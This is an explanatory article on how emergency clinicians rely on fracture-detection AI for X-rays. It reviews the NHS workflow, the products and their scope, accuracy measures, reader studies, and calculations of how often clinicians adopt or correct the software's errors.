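# Clinician over-reliance on fracture-detection AI and what it shows about human oversight

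## How fracture-detection AI is used in emergency departments

Fracture-detection AI is software that searches X-ray images for broken bones and draws a box around each one it finds. Emergency departments use it because the first person to read an X-ray there is often not an imaging specialist. A clinician looks at both the X-ray and the software's result, then makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment. When the software is wrong, the hospital depends on that clinician to notice. Over-reliance means accepting a result that the clinician should have rejected. Because hospitals now routinely work this way, fracture reading also provides evidence of how well people catch the mistakes of an AI system they are supposed to oversee.

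### One X-ray, from request to definitive report

*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) describes the usual process in Britain. It was published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which technologies to use. For example, a patient arrives with a painful wrist after a fall. A nurse, advanced clinical practitioner or doctor examines the wrist and requests an X-ray. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the images go to the hospital's picture archive, where staff store and view scans. The archive sends a copy to the fracture-detection software, which analyses it and returns extra images showing its result.

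Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, measured how long AI results took to arrive at a Danish hospital with two emergency departments, which uses a product called RBfracture. The results took 8 minutes on average and up to 23. To see the result, the clinician opens the X-ray and scrolls to the last image, a duplicate with the maker's name in the corner and a red box around any suspected fracture. If the X-ray was already open when the result arrived, the display did not refresh, and the clinician had to close the image and open it again. A clinician who read the X-ray quickly could therefore have made a decision before seeing the AI's result. Of the 56 staff who answered a survey there, 21 gave the delay as a reason for sometimes not using the tool.

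The first-line clinician is whoever reads the X-ray first and decides on treatment. At the Danish hospital this could be a doctor of any seniority, a medical student, a specialised trauma nurse or a member of the chiropractic staff. In Britain it is often a resident doctor or a nurse practitioner, and few people in this role have formal training in reading images, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol of the FRACT-AI study (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024). Unlike the software, these clinicians can ask the patient where it hurts and how the fall happened, and check whether the hand still grips.

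The clinician then applies a cast, refers the patient to a surgeon or fracture clinic, or sends the patient home. Later, a radiologist or a specially trained reporting radiographer reads the same X-ray and writes the definitive report. NICE recommends that this happen before the patient leaves, but clinical experts told its committee that the report can come days or weeks afterwards. The Danish departments hold a conference every weekday where an orthopaedic doctor and an imaging specialist review the emergency department's X-rays and records. If the later reading contradicts the earlier one in a way that matters, the hospital contacts the patient.

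### Missed fractures without AI

NICE estimates that diagnoses are missed or delayed in around 3% to 10% of cases. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for the SAMURAI-Fracture trial, cites a similar range of 3.7% to 8.7% of emergency X-rays.

Some hospitals report far fewer missed fractures. *Radiologic discrepancies in diagnosis of fractures in a Dutch teaching emergency department* (Mattijssen-Horstink, Langeraar and colleagues, 2020) found that 289 of 25,957 fractures were missed, or 1.1%. The researchers think this count is too low because it depended on staff filling in a complication form and, if nobody had spotted the break, on patients returning to the same hospital. Nearly half of the misses happened between 4 and 9 p.m., when the department was crowded and the radiologist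 was only on call.

Many misreadings do no harm. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* reports that emergency physicians and radiologists in an American emergency department disagreed on 6.5% of 16,111 X-rays of all kinds, and three quarters of these disagreements needed no action. The missed fractures in the Dutch hospital were more serious. Of the 289, 27 led to surgery and 132 to a cast or brace. For 110, nothing changed in the first week beyond a follow-up visit, mostly because the doctor had already started the right treatment based on the examination.

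The worst missed fractures lead to legal claims. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, examined 78 successful claims over missed fractures in *Clinical negligence claims in Emergency Departments in England* (2022). For 61 of these patients, the main harm was a period of pain. Eight had a lasting loss of function or a deformity, often because the bone had healed in the wrong position before anyone saw the break. Two died, one of them an older patient who had fallen in a care home. Two emergency clinicians read that patient's X-ray as normal, and the patient spent five weeks trying to walk on a broken hip, then died shortly after the operation.

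NHS Resolution calls the definitive report a "safety net", but the same claims show that it can fail. In 50 of the 78 claims, the patient had had the right X-ray. The first-line clinician misread it in 43 of those, and formal reporting also failed in 24. The reporter made an error in 16 of these 24, and in the other 8 the report was late, lost on the way or never written. In another case, the report correctly identified a fracture after two days, but the hospital took a further five weeks to recall the patient. These figures come only from successful claims, so they don't measure how often formal reporting works, but they do show why an early mistake still matters when a specialist will look at the X-ray again.

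### The products and what they leave out

NICE assessed five products and allowed the NHS to use all but qMSK while their makers collect more evidence. NICE's list describes the products' scope as follows, with "limbs" here meaning the appendicular skeleton, which includes the shoulder and pelvic girdles.

| Product (maker) | Bones covered | Ages | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView (Gleamer) | Limbs, ribs, thoracic and lumbar spine | 2 and over | Dislocation, joint effusion, bone lesion |
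| RBfracture (Radiobotics) | Limbs, ribs | 2 and over | Effusion of knee and elbow, blood and fat in the knee joint |
| Rayvolve (AZmed) | Limbs, ribs | Any | Dislocation, joint effusion, several chest conditions |
| TechCare Alert (Milvue) | Limbs, ribs | Any | Dislocation, elbow effusion, several chest conditions |
| qMSK (Qure.ai) | Limbs, ribs | Adults | None |

No product on the list covers the skull, the face or the neck. Coverage also varies by version and country. The RBfracture version in the SAMURAI-Fracture trial also reads the thoracic and lumbar spine, though the trial excludes spine X-rays of under-18s and all patients under two. Gleamer's *BoneView 1.1-US 510(k) Summary*, a filing with the American regulator, limits that version to the limbs in children but adds the pelvis, ribs and spine for adults. Milvue's American product checks for fractures and elbow effusions but not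 dislocations, according to AuntMinnie's *Milvue gets FDA nod for TechCare Trauma*. A clinician who does not know these limits may wrongly assume that an X-ray with no AI findings shows no dislocation or tumour.

### What appears on the screen

The software gives each suspicious area a confidence score and turns the score into a label. Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, describe the cut-offs of three products they tested on children's X-rays in Zurich. BoneView labels a result positive at about 90% confidence or more, doubtful from 50% to 90%, and negative below 50%. It draws a solid box around positive findings and a dashed box around doubtful ones. RBfracture also uses solid and dashed boxes, but its maker used test images to set the cut-offs so that at least 95% of solid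 boxes should contain a real fracture. An older version put a question mark beside weak findings. Milvue's software labels findings as doubtful from a score of only 10%.

"Doubtful" means something different in each product, and the scores are not the probability of a fracture. On the Zurich elbow X-rays, BoneView gave 157 doubtful results, of which 44 (28%) were fractures. On lower-leg X-rays, 40 of 66 doubtful results (61%) were fractures.

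A negative result gives the clinician no box to examine. BoneView displays a message that it found nothing, while the Danish clinicians see a duplicate X-ray with nothing drawn on it. This makes a missed fracture much harder to catch than a false alarm. If the software boxes a normal bone, the clinician can compare the marked spot with the place where the patient feels pain, but the only way to find a fracture it overlooked is to search the entire image again without the software's help. A negative result also doesn't show how close an area came to being marked, since one that BoneView scored at 45% looks the same as one it scored at 1%.

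Clinicians seem to trust positive results more than negative ones. In the survey by Jul and colleagues, 54 of 56 said that a positive result made them more confident in their own assessment, but only 32 said the same of a negative result. These are self-reports, though, and a clinician who says they distrust negative results may still rely on one when sending a patient home.

### Measuring accuracy

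Researchers score a reading by comparing it with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as the truth. This is usually the definitive report or a diagnosis agreed on by several specialists. Suppose that 100 patients have an X-ray and 30 of them have a fracture, close to the 800 in 3,000 that the SAMURAI-Fracture researchers expect. Suppose also that the software correctly classifies 90% of the patients with a fracture and 90% of those without.

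| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks a fracture | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| AI marks nothing | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whom the AI marks: 27 of 30, or 90%. The other 3 are missed fractures.
- Specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom the AI leaves unmarked: 63 of 70, or 90%. The other 7 are false alarms.
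- Positive predictive value is the share of marked patients who do have a fracture: 27 of 34, or 79%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unmarked patients who really have none: 63 of 66, or 95%.

A clinician deciding whether to trust a box, or the absence of one, needs the software's predictive values, which depend on how common fractures are. FRACT-AI used a set of X-rays in which half show a fracture. In such a set, the same software would have positive and negative predictive values of 90%. In an ordinary department, where fewer X-rays show a fracture, its positive predictive value would be lower and its negative predictive value higher.

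How doubtful results are counted matters as much. When Altmann-Schneider and colleagues counted RBfracture's doubtful results on elbows as fractures, its sensitivity was 87.5% and its specificity 86.8%. When they counted them as negative, sensitivity fell to 72.8% and specificity rose to 98.7%. Even with doubtful results counted as fractures, the negative predictive value was 88%, so about one in eight elbows with a negative result had a fracture.

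### Caught, absorbed and shared errors

Each of the ten wrong results in the table can lead to a caught, absorbed or shared error, depending on the clinician. In a caught error, the clinician rejects the wrong result and the final diagnosis is right. For example, the software marks a normal growth plate in a child's wrist as a fracture, but the nurse practitioner recognises it and records no fracture. In an absorbed error, the clinician accepts the wrong result even though their unaided reading was, or would have been, right. For example, the software misses a faint line across the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and a doctor who would have noticed it without the software sends the patient home without a cast. In a shared error, the clinician accepts the wrong result but would have made the same mistake without the software. For example, the software misses a barely visible hip fracture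 that the doctor would also have missed alone.

An absorbed error, where the software made the diagnosis worse, looks the same in the patient's notes as a shared error, where it did not, and leaves the patient equally badly off. Telling them apart requires the clinician's unaided reading of the same image, which ordinary departments do not collect. Reader studies collect it by having clinicians read a fixed set of images with and without AI. The plan for FRACT-AI was for 18 clinicians from six professions to read 500 X-rays unaided, then read them again with BoneView's results after a month's gap to let memories fade.

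Over-reliance also includes accepting false alarms, as when a doctor accepts a box around an old, healed ankle injury and refers the patient to a fracture clinic unnecessarily. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, ignoring or rejecting a correct result. For example, the software correctly boxes a small buckle fracture in a child's forearm, but the doctor has dismissed several false alarms that day and dismisses this result too. A hospital can have both problems at once, and efforts to reduce one may worsen the other.

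Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance on fracture-detection AI. For example, a doctor may see a break in the outline of a bone and find the patient tender at exactly that spot, but still give more weight to the AI's result, which shows no fracture. Time pressure can also lead to over-reliance. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept the same result without looking closely at the X-ray.

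### Why fracture reading is informative about oversight

First-line clinicians can look for fractures without the software, so researchers can measure what they would have concluded alone. This shows whether the AI's mistake changed the clinician's answer or merely went unnoticed. The correct diagnosis also often becomes clear later, through the definitive report, a CT scan or a patient who returns still in pain, so researchers can count mistakes that nobody recognised at the time.

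The later diagnosis used to check the first reading can also be wrong. In the Dutch hospital, the radiologist also overlooked 94 of the 289 missed fractures, and the emergency doctor, radiologist and surgeon all overlooked 35. Of those 35, 12 could not be seen on the first X-ray even in hindsight. AI can weaken the check further if the second reader also sees its result. In SAMURAI-Fracture, the specialists who write the definitive reports will have access to the software's output, as they would in everyday practice, and nobody will independently re-examine disputed cases. If the software, the clinician and the specialist all miss the same fracture, the trial will count the negative result as correct unless the patient comes back.

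## How much AI help improves fracture detection on average

Clinicians in reader studies find more fractures with AI than without it, and most of these studies report no rise in false alarms. In the main studies, sensitivity improved by 4 to 18 percentage points, and clinicians who missed the most fractures on their own usually gained the most. But aided clinicians often do no better than the AI alone, and the tests differ from emergency work in ways that may exaggerate the benefit. Average gains also don't show how often clinicians accept the AI's mistakes.

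### How a reader study works

In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, Bachmann, Gunes and colleagues (2024) selected 340 old X-ray examinations from more than 4,800 held by an American company that reads X-rays remotely. Each examination included all the images of one patient's injury. They balanced the set by body part and age, aimed for a fracture in half of the cases, and left out patients with casts or implants.

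To establish the reference standard, two radiologists separately drew a box around every fracture, and a third settled the 68 examinations on which they disagreed. The researchers dropped six examinations because all three radiologists disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Bachmann and colleagues used a crossover design. They showed the AI's results for half of the examinations in the first session and for the other half in the second, at least four weeks later. This stops practice from favouring either condition. But in FRACT-AI, everyone read unaided first, so anything they learned in the first round could make the AI look more helpful than it was.

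Some researchers instead have clinicians take a second look in the same session. The clinician records a diagnosis, sees the AI's result and may then change the diagnosis. This shows directly which diagnoses changed after the clinician saw the result. But it also makes clinicians commit to their own reading first, which they might not do in a busy department.

Scoring rules also affect the results. Bachmann and colleagues asked clinicians to place a dot on each fracture, and a dot counted if it fell inside the radiologists' box. Sensitivity per patient required the clinician to find every fracture in the examination, while sensitivity per fracture counted each one separately. A clinician who finds a broken wrist but misses a broken thumb in the same patient therefore scores zero out of one per patient, but one out of two per fracture.

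### Results from 2021 to 2024

*Assessment of an AI Aid in Detection of Adult Appendicular Skeletal Fractures* (Duron, Ducarouge and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version of BoneView with six radiologists and six emergency physicians. The X-rays came from 600 adults, half of them with a fracture, at 17 French medical centres. Each clinician read the X-rays of 300 patients with AI and those of the other 300 without. No clinician saw the same X-ray twice, so memory could not affect the result, but the study also can't show whether seeing the AI's output would have changed a particular clinician's answer on a particular X-ray.

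With AI help, average sensitivity rose from 70.8% to 79.4%, and specificity from 89.5% to 93.6%. The emergency physicians' sensitivity rose from 61% to 74%, still below the 80% that the radiologists reached without help.

Bachmann and colleagues tested RBfracture with 15 clinicians from Danish hospitals: nurses, radiographers, and doctors training in emergency medicine, orthopaedics or radiology. With AI, sensitivity rose from 72% to 80% and specificity from 81% to 85%. The average clinician missed 38 fractures with AI instead of 53 without it. Most of the benefit was in subtle fractures and patients with several fractures, where sensitivity rose from 60% to 71%, compared with a rise of only 3 percentage points for obvious fractures. On one elbow X-ray, 11 of the 15 clinicians missed a fracture unaided, and all 15 found it with AI.

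### Newer results

FRACT-AI's results appeared on a public study register in January 2026. Novak and colleagues report that with AI help, sensitivity for fractures rose from 81.5% to 85.5% and specificity from 84.2% to 90.9%. Reading time hardly changed, at about 43 seconds per case. The gain in sensitivity was in the score per patient. When the researchers scored every image separately, sensitivity fell from 61.1% to 59.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The score per patient is closer to what matters for treatment, because a clinician can find a fracture on one view without marking it on another.

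The FRACT-AI results are still only tables, without a full paper, and they contain inconsistencies. The register entry, ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), gives a final enrolment of 16 clinicians, but the results list 18. The tables also show identical sensitivity and specificity for nurse practitioners and physiotherapists, to the last decimal, but different overall scores, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

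The other Oxford study's design is better suited to measuring over-reliance. ISRCTN's *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026) describes a second-look test with 28 clinicians. The researchers plan to measure clinicians' agreement with the AI separately for its right and wrong outputs. They finished collecting data in February 2026, but the register entry, last edited that March, lists no results, and the study still appears to be unpublished.

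In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a rare injury in children under eight, a break in the neck of the thigh bone. They trained a model at three Chinese hospitals and tested it on 82 X-rays from a fourth. Five doctors read these X-rays unaided, then with AI four weeks later. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random X-ray with a fracture as more suspicious than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

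With AI, the average AUC of the three less experienced doctors rose from 0.735 to 0.818. The two senior radiologists' AUCs barely changed, rising from 0.862 to 0.873 and from 0.874 to 0.886. The number of cases was small, and the less experienced doctors' gains in sensitivity amount to between two and four extra fractures out of 26. The paper also contains arithmetic errors, such as giving 51 out of 56 as 86.0% when it is 91.1%.

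The newest study, *MSK-LLaVA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), built and tested a model that writes a short report on the X-ray instead of only drawing boxes. Three doctors with less than a year of emergency experience read 116 examinations with and without the model's reports and a heat map of suspicious areas. With the AI's help, their sensitivity rose from 76.6% to 94.3%, while their specificity fell from 96.1% to 94.2%, which could be due to chance. The researchers balanced the order of aided and unaided reading, but three doctors are too few to represent junior doctors in general.

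| Study | Readers | Unaided sensitivity / specificity | Aided sensitivity / specificity | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duron and colleagues | 12 | 70.8% / 89.5% | 79.4% / 93.6% | AUC only |
| Bachmann and colleagues | 15 | 72% / 81% | 80% / 85% | 92% / 88% |
| Novak and colleagues | 18 | 81.5% / 84.2% | 85.5% / 90.9% | 85.1% / 89.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 76.6% / 96.1% | 94.3% / 94.2% | 95.7% / 92.8% |

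*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 studies published up to September 2025. Pooled sensitivity was 73% without AI and 87% with it, while specificity was 94% without AI and 95% with it. These figures include CT and MRI scans. For X-rays alone, sensitivity was 12 percentage points higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9 to 15). Specificity fell in some studies, though not on average.

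The November 2026 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covered AI alone, which that meta-analysis did not. It gives a sensitivity of 82% to 92% and a specificity of 69% to 89% for AI reading fractures by itself, and rates this evidence as low in strength. The reviewers had more confidence that AI improves human reading of X-rays, but did not pool the results because the studies differed too much. For children, the 2025 meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* found no difference in pooled specificity between AI alone and human readers.

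### Who gains most

Less experienced clinicians usually gain more from AI help. Zhang and colleagues estimate that sensitivity rose by 21 points for junior clinicians (interval 14 to 28) and 10 points for senior ones (interval −2 to 23). The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Profession seems to matter mainly because it affects how many fractures a person misses unaided. In Duron and colleagues' study, emergency physicians gained 13 points and radiologists about 4. Once the researchers adjusted for unaided sensitivity, they no longer found a larger gain for emergency physicians. The Danish results fit this explanation. Trauma nurses missed the most fractures unaided, 79 on average, and AI reduced this to 57. Radiology trainees' misses fell from 31 to 25. AI narrowed the gap, but nurses with AI still missed far more fractures than radiology trainees without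 it.

Gains also vary by body part. On hip and pelvis X-rays, where RBfracture alone found every fracture in the Danish test, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 78% to 92%. For elbows and arms, sensitivity rose by only 5 points, which could be due to chance, though false alarms fell. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) concludes that the benefit is most consistent for hips and limbs. For ribs, better detection sometimes comes with more false alarms, and on neck X-rays the AI alone finds fewer fractures than radiologists do.

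### Whether aided clinicians beat the AI alone

Results are mixed on whether clinicians with AI outperform both unaided clinicians and the software alone, as they might if each corrected the other's mistakes. In the Danish study, RBfracture alone had higher sensitivity and specificity than the aided clinicians did on average, and no professional group matched its overall performance. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the clinicians would have scored higher on this test if they had fully trusted the software. However, clinicians who accepted every result would have caught none of its mistakes. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers scored the AI by how much of the radiologists' box it covered and the clinicians by where they placed a dot.

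In FRACT-AI, clinicians using BoneView scored about the same as BoneView alone. With AI help, the three doctors Lee and colleagues tested also scored close to the AI alone, with slightly lower sensitivity and slightly higher specificity. Among the doctors reading images of children's hips, the less experienced ones stayed below the AI's AUC of 0.873 even with its help, while the two senior doctors matched or slightly exceeded it.

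Skilled readers using AI have outperformed the AI alone. In *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* (2023), radiologists in training reached a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 97.4% with AI, compared with 86.9% and 84.7% for the AI alone, so they must have rejected most of its false alarms. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of brittle bone disease, radiologists aided by a weaker AI reached an accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 74.8% for the AI alone. Clinicians can therefore improve a lot on the AI's result, but those most likely to do so are specialists, who are often not the first to read an emergency X-ray.

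### How far the averages can be trusted

Many of these test sets contain far more fractures, and harder ones, than an ordinary department sees. Duron and colleagues excluded 419 examinations that showed only obvious fractures, which gave AI more room to help. The Danish study kept obvious fractures, but they made up only about half of the total. It found gains of 3 points on obvious fractures and 11 on the rest, with an average of 8. If four in five fractures were obvious, the average would be under 5. Clinicians who notice that half of the patients have a fracture may also become more willing to report one.

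Zhang and colleagues warn that such test sets may have inflated their pooled figures. They compared studies with and without this problem statistically and found no clear difference in accuracy with AI help, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

The French and Danish clinicians saw no notes and could not examine the patient, which probably also lowered their accuracy without AI. A reader study can therefore overstate the AI's benefit and understate the clinician's ability to catch its errors.

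The effect of working conditions is harder to predict. The French clinicians had no time limit, and the Danish ones read X-rays in their spare time on their own computers. Duron and colleagues acknowledge that people may look more carefully than usual when they know researchers will score their answers. Tired clinicians might miss more fractures unaided, which would make AI more useful, but they might also accept its mistakes more readily.

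Manufacturers have been closely involved in the best-known studies. Gleamer funded and designed the French study and assembled its X-rays, although people outside the company analysed the data. All three radiologists who set the reference standard had financial ties to Gleamer, and one was its co-founder. Four of the Danish study's eight authors worked for Radiobotics, which makes RBfracture. One of them, the first author, checked which examinations were eligible and decided which fractures were obvious.

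Public money paid for FRACT-AI, though its protocol, by Novak and colleagues, lists an affiliation with Gleamer. Its 4-point gain in sensitivity is about half the gain in the two company-linked studies. The smaller gain doesn't prove that funding biased the other two studies, because the FRACT-AI clinicians were more accurate to begin with and a third of them were radiologists or reporting radiographers.

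NICE raised several of these problems when its committee reviewed 16 studies for its draft guidance. Clinical experts told the committee that unaided clinicians in the studies did worse than they would expect in practice, so the measured benefit of AI might be too high. Most of the studies were retrospective and compared selected patients with and without fractures. None took place in British urgent care, and some tested radiologists instead of the staff who would normally read the X-ray first. One expert questioned why unaided clinicians in one study had been more accurate on children than on adults, since children's X-rays are usually harder to read.

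The committee's most serious criticism was that, in some studies, the specialists who decided the correct answer had used the AI's result. SAMURAI-Fracture has the same weakness. One of the studies the committee criticised, which tested only radiologists, supplied the accuracy figures for three of the products in NICE's cost estimates.

Since that review, the FRACT-AI study has tested clinicians from five NHS trusts, but on old X-rays rather than during patient care. According to the ISRCTN registry, Radiobotics is funding a study that is due to run until December 2026 at sites including the emergency department of Stoke Mandeville Hospital in England.

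### Absorbed errors behind a better average

Even a perfectly measured average shows only the net effect of clinicians correcting some wrong answers and losing some right ones. The dislocation results in FRACT-AI may show how right answers are lost. BoneView alone found 66.7% of dislocations, while clinicians found 86.1% without its help and 82.4% with it. There were too few dislocations to distinguish this drop from chance, but it is what we would expect if clinicians adopted some of BoneView's errors.

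An overall improvement can hide errors that doctors accept from the AI. In the study by Lee and colleagues, three doctors each read 116 examinations with and without AI, giving 348 readings in each condition. They got 307 right without AI and 328 right with it, a net gain of 21. The AI's reports missed two fractures and raised five false alarms, so the doctors faced a wrong report in 21 readings and could have accepted the error in any of them.

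With AI, the doctors missed a fracture in 8 readings and raised a false alarm in 12. Up to 6 of those misses could be absorbed errors, because each of the three doctors saw both of the AI's missed fractures. All 12 false alarms could be absorbed errors too. The published totals therefore fit two very different accounts of what happened:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
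|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible losses | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Most possible absorbed errors | 39 | 18 | 21 |

Both rows have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. But in the second row, the doctors would have abandoned a correct answer they had reached alone to follow the AI in 18 of the 21 readings where it was wrong.

Clinicians change some of their answers between sessions regardless of the AI, so the AI is not responsible for every correct answer that becomes wrong in the aided session. In the Danish study, RBfracture missed a badly displaced collarbone fracture that 11 of the 15 clinicians found unaided. In the aided session 14 found it, although the software had marked nothing there. To separate the errors clinicians adopt from the AI from this ordinary variation, researchers also need to know how often answers change without AI.

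## How often clinicians accept or reject a wrong fracture result

Few fracture studies include enough data to estimate how often clinicians abandon a right answer because the AI is wrong. When the AI was wrong about an X-ray they had read correctly on their own, two radiology residents in Berlin gave up the right answer about 1% to 3% of the time. Three junior doctors in Leipzig did so 12% to 33% of the time. Seven radiologists reading X-rays of children with brittle bones did so 15% to 19% of the time, though some of those changes were ordinary inconsistency between two sessions. The three papers don't report these rates, which were calculated from their published totals. The ranges are wide because the totals don't show how often the clinician and the AI were wrong about the same X-ray.

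### Eight outcomes for each X-ray

The unaided reading, the AI output and the aided reading can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026) list them in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. The last column below adds an invented example of a doctor who reads 200 X-rays.

| Unaided reading | AI output | Aided reading | Outcome | Example |
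|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement on the right answer | 160 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer lost although the AI supported it | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Caught error | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Absorbed error | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct output rejected | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Caught error, after a wrong first reading | 0 |
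| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 5 |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first reading and the AI agree, the final answer shows little about reliance. If a doctor sees no fracture, the software marks none, and the doctor records a normal X-ray, the doctor may have trusted the software or ignored it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify shared errors. In the older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe, any accepted wrong output counts as over-reliance, so the doctor in the example over-relied on the AI 8 times out of 20. A newer approach counts only the 3 absorbed errors, because the AI did not change the doctor's answer in the other 5 cases. The first count is useful for measuring how often the doctor failed to catch the software's errors, and the second for measuring how often the software made the doctor's answer worse.

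### Absorption, correction and disagreement

The absorption rate is the share of right answers that a clinician gives up when the AI is wrong:

absorption rate = absorbed errors ÷ X-rays where the unaided reading is right and the AI is wrong

In the example this is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The correction rate is the equivalent for helpful changes:

correction rate = corrections ÷ X-rays where the unaided reading is wrong and the AI is right

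Here the rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Both rates would be 0% for a clinician who ignored the AI and 100% for one who always followed it. A good overseer has a low absorption rate and a high correction rate, which requires telling the AI's right results from its wrong ones.

Experiments outside medicine use the same two quantities under other names. "Relative AI reliance" is the correction rate, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of right answers kept, or one minus the absorption rate. An older measure of automation bias, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces to a 2012 review, counts absorbed errors as "negative consultations", where a person abandons a right judgement for a wrong output.

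The doctor adopted 3 of the AI's errors, and how serious that looks depends on the denominator. Those errors are 1.5% of all 200 X-rays, 9% of the 35 on which the doctor and the AI first disagreed (the denominator Raees and Papangelis use for over-reliance), and 20% of the 15 chances to adopt an error. A hospital needs the first figure to know how many patients the AI harms and the last to judge whether clinicians can resist a wrong result.

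A third measure is the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right. Before seeing the AI's result, the doctor in the example was right in 15 of the 35 disagreements, or 43%. After seeing it, the doctor was right in 22 of the same 35 cases, or 63%.

Hospitals can more easily compare the AI's result with the doctor's final diagnosis, since this requires no unaided reading. But this comparison misses the errors that matter most here, those where the doctor ended up agreeing with a wrong AI result. The doctor's final answer differs from the AI's on 22 X-rays, and none of the 3 absorbed errors is among them. If clinicians accepted every AI result, an audit of disagreements would have no cases to examine.

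*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares AI results with the diagnoses of radiologists who could consult the AI if they wished. The two disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI was wrong in 68 cases and the radiologists in 76. Because these add up to exactly 144, the totals include no case in which both were wrong, which is hard to believe of so many difficult X-rays. The method for establishing the truth probably could not reveal an error on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

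### The Leipzig study

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative results for junior doctors. The study covered 1,672 X-ray examinations of patients aged 2 to 17 who came to a children's emergency department in Leipzig between March and October 2023. It used consecutive examinations instead of picking hard ones, and left out follow-up images of known fractures. Even so, 46% of the examinations showed a fracture.

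Two of the readers were residents in paediatric surgery with three and six months' experience of reading children's X-rays. The other was a radiology resident with two years' experience. For each examination they received the patient's history and clinical findings, then recorded whether there was a fracture and where. They then saw RBfracture's result and gave a second answer, but could not change the first. They had no time limit and received no feedback on their performance.

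Two experienced paediatric radiologists set the reference standard using the X-rays, later images, the patient's progress and findings from surgery where available. An examination with several fractures counted as right only if the reader found all of them.

The residents were right in 87.5% of examinations without AI and 90.1% with it. Seeing the AI's result led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of the 5,016 pairs of readings (about 206) and to abandon a right one in 1.5% (about 75). The average resident missed 129 fractures without AI and 100 with it.

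| Resident | Sensitivity, unaided → aided | Specificity, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% → 84.9% | 92.9% → 96.3% |
| 2 | 89.9% → 93.4% | 84.7% → 86.4% |
| 3 | 78.1% → 83.8% | 94.5% → 94.6% |

With the AI's help, the first resident mainly raised fewer false alarms, while the third found many more fractures and raised about as many false alarms as before.

The residents rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). Their average ratings were between 3.24 and 3.84 when their diagnosis was right, but only between 1.43 and 2.06 for answers they later changed because of the AI. The residents therefore mostly used the AI to change answers they already doubted.

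When the AI led the residents to change a wrong diagnosis to the right one, two of the three became more confident, by 0.40 and 0.30 points. When it led them to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one, all three became less confident, by 0.11, 0.55 and 0.81 points, although the 0.11-point drop could be due to chance. The residents seem to have had some sense that they were making a mistake but changed their answers anyway.

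### The absorption rate in Leipzig

The 1.5% loss understates how readily residents accepted the AI's errors, because the AI was right in 87% of examinations, leaving no error to accept. Ziegner and colleagues do not report how often a resident was right while the AI was wrong, so the rate at which residents accepted its errors has to be calculated from the totals.

If the AI was equally likely to be wrong whether or not a resident had misread the examination, the residents would have been right on their own and the AI wrong in 87.5% × 13% = 11.4% of readings. The residents changed a right answer to a wrong one in 1.5% of readings, or about 13% of the cases in which the AI could have misled them. They would have been wrong on their own and the AI right in 12.5% × 87% = 10.9% of readings. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 4.1% of readings, or about 38% of the cases in which the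 AI could have corrected them.

Under the same assumption, the residents and the AI disagreed in about 22% of readings. In these disagreements, the residents were right 51% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 63% of the time afterwards.

However, human and AI errors are rarely independent. The AI often mistook the growing end of the fifth metatarsal, a bone on the outer side of the foot, for a fracture, and it had trouble with the irregular shapes of children's toes. Ziegner and colleagues note that beginners find both especially hard. If the residents and the AI tended to fail on the same examinations, there were fewer cases in which the AI could lead the residents from a right answer to a wrong one, and the 1.5% they lost was a larger share of those cases.

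The totals still show that the residents and the AI could both have been wrong in anywhere from 0% to 8.4% of readings. The residents were wrong in 12.5% of all readings, and in 4.1% of all readings they corrected their error after seeing a correct AI result.

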